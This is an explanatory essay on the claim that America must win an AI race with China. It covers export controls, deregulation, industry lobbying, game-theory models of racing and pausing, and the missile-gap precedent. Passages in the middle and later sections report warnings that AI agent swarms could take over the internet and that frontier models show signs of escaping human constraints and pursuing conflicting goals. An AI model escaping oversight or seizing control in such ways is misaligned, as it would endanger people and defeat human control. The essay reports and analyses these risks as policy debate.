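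Second place would be last place in the slogan's sense only if the United States could also make China's own AI useless, for example by disabling its data centers. China might then be even worse off than the countries behind it, because the United States would have a strong reason to attack China's AI but little reason to attack India's.

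## What happens when governments act on the claim?

American officials who agree that their country must win in AI have disagreed about whether to sell chips to China. The Biden administration restricted exports, partly because some officials thought that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would dominate for good. Several of President Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near. David Sacks, formerly the White House AI czar, said winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and he would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to make its own. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes both positions. The belief that America must win has had a much more consistent effect on regulation at home.

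### An argument against regulation

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that required AI developers to share safety test results with the government. His AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", followed in July. It called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centers and power supplies faster, discouraging states from regulating AI, and having the government, especially the Pentagon, buy more AI. It also called for deleting references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks, as the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Those deletions would not obviously help America beat China.

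Both parties use the argument. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Republican senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws said in advertisements that China must not get the upper hand.

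When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI faster, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that within six to twelve months, AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked AI companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and he wanted democratic governments to agree on safety standards and negotiate with China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Trump called the fears "a hoax" and said that America had to stay ahead of China.

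Sacks replied that companies worried about their models could slow down without anyone's permission. He suspected Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, just as the administration says America would if it slowed down alone. The government could solve this problem for companies, at least within the United States, by binding them all to the same rules, but nobody can do the same for countries.

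Trump was open to some safeguards. In September he told reporters that "we can put guardrails", as Superville and Tang reported. The day after meeting Chinese president Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's own record of the meeting adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

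### How companies promoted the race

In 2017, Altman warned officials from American intelligence that China was already running an "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The story comes from the New Yorker, and Transformer uses it as an early example of a habit that spread through the industry:

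- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. He was there to answer for a scandal over Facebook users' data.
- In 2024, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them.
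- In 2025, OpenAI's advice to the White House on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. One of its requests was for looser copyright rules on training data.
- That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that it thinks would help China gain AI superiority.

Companies that sell AI to the military had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

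The companies say they are worried about what China would do with the lead. Amodei has argued that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first, and he wants tighter export controls. Palantir's Alex Karp says that either America or its adversaries will own AI. Nvidia calls the export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's idea of how America should win tends to suit its business, since export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Nvidia sells chips. Amodei's call for a slowdown is harder to explain this way, because it would restrict Anthropic too.

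Transformer discloses that its own main funder also funded RAND and CSET, two research organizations that influenced the Biden administration's policy. Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. None of this shows that the threat is false, since a company can profit from a correct warning. But officials should check such a warning against evidence that the company didn't supply.

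### Why a bigger prize means less safety

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, the best-known model of how an AI race affects safety. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down:

speed = skill − safety

The fastest team wins. If it chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working as intended and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the losers, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, which is close to the claim that second place is last place.

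In a simple case, two teams are each equally likely to have any skill from 0 to 1, and neither knows its own skill or its rival's. If e is 1, so the loser gets nothing, both teams do best by choosing a safety level of 0.5, which gives the race a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster. At that level, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by about one percentage point but makes a win one percentage point less likely to be safe, and the two effects cancel out. If e is 0.5, so the loser keeps half the prize, both teams choose complete safety. The two cases differ only in the value of second place.

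Adding more teams increases the danger. With five teams and e at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's skill, because two teams that know they are nearly equal in skill have a strong reason to reduce safety.

### When would a country choose to pause?

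In that model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, changed this. In their model, two countries each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or to pause until they can build it safely. Racing brings a 15 percent chance that the winner loses control of its AI, and pausing removes that risk. Two quantities describe what is at stake:

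- **Winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. At W = 1 the winner takes everything, and at W = 0 the loser does just as well.
- **Cost of uncontrolled AI (C)** is the harm to both countries if either one loses control, measured against the value of a safe win. At C = 5, the harm is five times as large as that value.

The chance of winning follows a version of Hirshleifer's difference formula. Let Q be a country's chance of losing when both countries make the same choice. With a fairly predictable race, the paper's conditions come to roughly this:

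pause if the rival also pauses: C ≥ 5.2 × W × Q − 1

pause even if the rival races: C ≥ 19.7 × W × Q − 1

Q is 0.5 for two countries that are exactly level. The table shows how bad each country would have to consider an uncontrolled AI to be.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C of 1.6 or more | 8.9 or more |
| 0.7 | 0.8 or more | 5.9 or more |
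| 0.3 | any C | 2.0 or more |
| 0.1 | any C | any C |

At W = 1, both countries race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers a joint pause to a joint race but will race if it expects the other to, so the result depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, both pause. At W = 0.3, a joint pause is stable even if a government thinks losing control would be no worse than total defeat. Governments that overestimate the winner's advantage can therefore end up in a race that neither would want if it knew the true value of second place.

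A large lead gives the two countries different incentives. Suppose W is 1 and the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both raced. Once C reaches about 1, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the follower keeps racing unless C is at least 3.7, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. Uncertainty makes pausing more attractive because racing then gives less of an advantage. If the outcome is twice as uncertain, the two figures in the top row of the table fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

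Governments act on their estimates of C, which Roussel and colleagues think are rising. They cite AI scientists' statements in 2023, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that Britain, America and others then set up. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe.

The exact thresholds are only rough guides. The 15 percent risk comes from surveys of experts who disagree widely, and no real pause would make AI perfectly safe. Each country also chooses only once in the model, while real governments can watch each other and change course. The effect of W is more trustworthy because it appears in both models. In each, the more a country expects to lose by coming second, the more risk it will accept to come first.

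### The missile gap

The United States has acted before on a mistaken belief about a race. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

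John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because U-2 spy planes had found so few missiles, but he didn't want to reveal what the planes had seen. In February 1961, soon after Kennedy took office, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap. Satellite photographs confirmed this the same year. The Soviet Union had only about four ICBM launchers ready for use, and the United States was well ahead.

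Kennedy sped up the American missile program anyway. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines that carried Polaris missiles. The false belief in a missile gap was only part of the reason, since Eisenhower had started both programs and Kennedy expanded them after his officials knew the belief was false. But Kennedy had promised to close the gap, and the Air Force and Congress wanted more missiles. In 1962, Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness in ICBMs. The Soviet Union then built so many ICBMs that it passed the United States in number around 1970.

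The story resembles the AI race in some ways. Jamieson's forecast that China would spend $70 billion on AI had a similar history to the 1958 missile estimate, and people who stood to gain from military spending promoted both fears. Arbel and Tokson worry about the same feedback, in which each country's investment looks aggressive to the other and prompts it to invest more.

Unlike the Soviet Union during the missile gap, China really is a close competitor. The Soviet Union had about four ICBM launchers when Americans feared hundreds, while anyone can download Chinese AI models and confirm that they are only months behind. Americans also mostly believe, correctly, that they are ahead. They could still be wrong about whether China is aiming for superintelligence, or about how much it would gain from it. These questions are harder to check, because satellites could count Soviet missiles but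 can't show what Chinese leaders want or what superintelligence would do for them. Data centers also have civilian uses, so a needless AI build-up would waste less than a needless missile build-up did.

The Chinese scholars Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* that comparing AI to nuclear technology hides real differences between the two, and that thinking of AI as a second Cold War leaves out every country except the two largest.

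### Does Beijing believe it?

China announced in 2017 that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and its officials plainly think AI matters to national power. In the commentary *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (September 2026), Zhou Li writes that all the major countries regard AI as the key to the "commanding heights" of future development and are competing fiercely for it. This is close to the American view that leading in AI brings broad benefits, but it doesn't imply that the country in second place gets nothing.

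China's official plans treat AI mainly as a general-purpose technology. The country's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. According to Transformer, the "AI Plus" plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI sounds less dramatic than the English one because it can mean AI with many uses.

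The clearest official statement about the dangers appeared on November 16, 2026, in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. It also warns that military AI shortens decision time, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. In the moratorium model, these warnings amount to an official Chinese statement that C could be very high.

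Qing Yuan doesn't call for a slowdown. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up on the journal's website, calls for keeping AI under human control while leaving industry room to experiment. It proposes starting cooperation in less sensitive areas such as disaster relief and public health. The original essay blames unnamed countries for splitting the AI supply chain with export controls. China would benefit if those controls ended, and a country that is behind usually has less to lose from talk of cooperation. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, but it may reflect only the journal's view and not a change in policy.

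Specialists disagree about how much China wants AGI. Sheehan says the Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. Transformer adds that the government hasn't pooled the country's compute, as it would probably have to for a serious national AGI project. Kyle Chan of Brookings sees Chinese developers competing on efficiency, adoption and robots instead. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET have long argued that China is pursuing AGI seriously, and that Americans overlook this because much of the work uses approaches other than large language models, such as imitating the brain. Both views could be right, since a government can pay for AGI research without treating it as a race it must win this decade.

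Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the official plans. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. The government's behavior suggests less urgency. It limits purchases of Nvidia's chips to help Chinese chipmakers, which would be a strange choice if it thought a few months' delay would make China lose everything.

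That could change if Chinese leaders come to believe the American slogan. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about a remark by a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The participant said the Action Plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

### The case for staying ahead

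People who want America to keep racing can accept that racing is dangerous. They argue that slowing down alone would be worse, and the moratorium model gives this argument considerable support. If two countries are level and one pauses while the other races, the pausing country's chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 percent. The chance that someone loses control of AI falls only from 15 percent to about 12, because the country that kept racing will probably win. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made the same point when it wrote that a one-sided ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China."

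Many Americans also care who wins for reasons other than market share. Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could help a government control its people permanently. If he was right, a Chinese victory might be a disaster even if the AI worked perfectly.

Aschenbrenner also argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of it for safety work during an intelligence explosion. A country six months ahead could stop for three months to fix a dangerous model and still be in front, but a two-week lead would be too short for that.

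Both models agree with him up to a point. If the leader in the moratorium model would win 90 percent of the time, pausing alone lowers its chance of winning to 67 percent, but it cuts the risk of losing control from 15 percent to 5. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when the teams know each other's skill, the leader can afford a safety level of

size of the lead ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. If it chose any more, the follower could profit by skipping safety and overtaking. With e at 1, a lead of 0.2 pays for a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.4 pays for 0.4. But the leader can also get from 0.2 to 0.4 with the smaller lead if e falls to 0.5. Making second place less terrible does as much for safety as doubling the lead.

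The argument also depends on the leader being willing to give up some of its lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned. In September, Amodei asked the country to do something close to what Aschenbrenner had described, and Trump refused because he wanted to keep the lead. Defenders of the argument can reply that no intelligence explosion had begun and that a lead of a few months is too small to give up early. That may be right, but a government that believes second place is last place will have a reason to keep every month of its lead, however large the lead becomes.

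Rendall and colleagues see further problems. China might not accept American terms, and an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

How a country gets its lead also matters. A lead gained by skipping safety tests disappears once the tests resume. Export controls can lengthen the lead without making American AI less safe, so Amodei can consistently support both tighter controls and a slowdown. But China cites those controls as a reason for the two countries' lack of trust, so the controls may make a joint pause harder to arrange. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473*, RAND advises America to spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows which path to superintelligence is best.

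Most proposed regulation would delay AI development far less than a pause would. Suppose a required safety test delays every American model by two weeks, and the American lead shrinks from four months to three and a half. If capability doubles every six months, American models go from being 1.6 times as capable as Chinese ones to 1.5 times. If it doubles every month, they go from 16 times to 11 times, which still leaves America well ahead. Arbel and Tokson think regulators should weigh delays like these against the benefits of regulation, as they do for drugs and cars. The value of the test depends on how likely it is to catch something dangerous.
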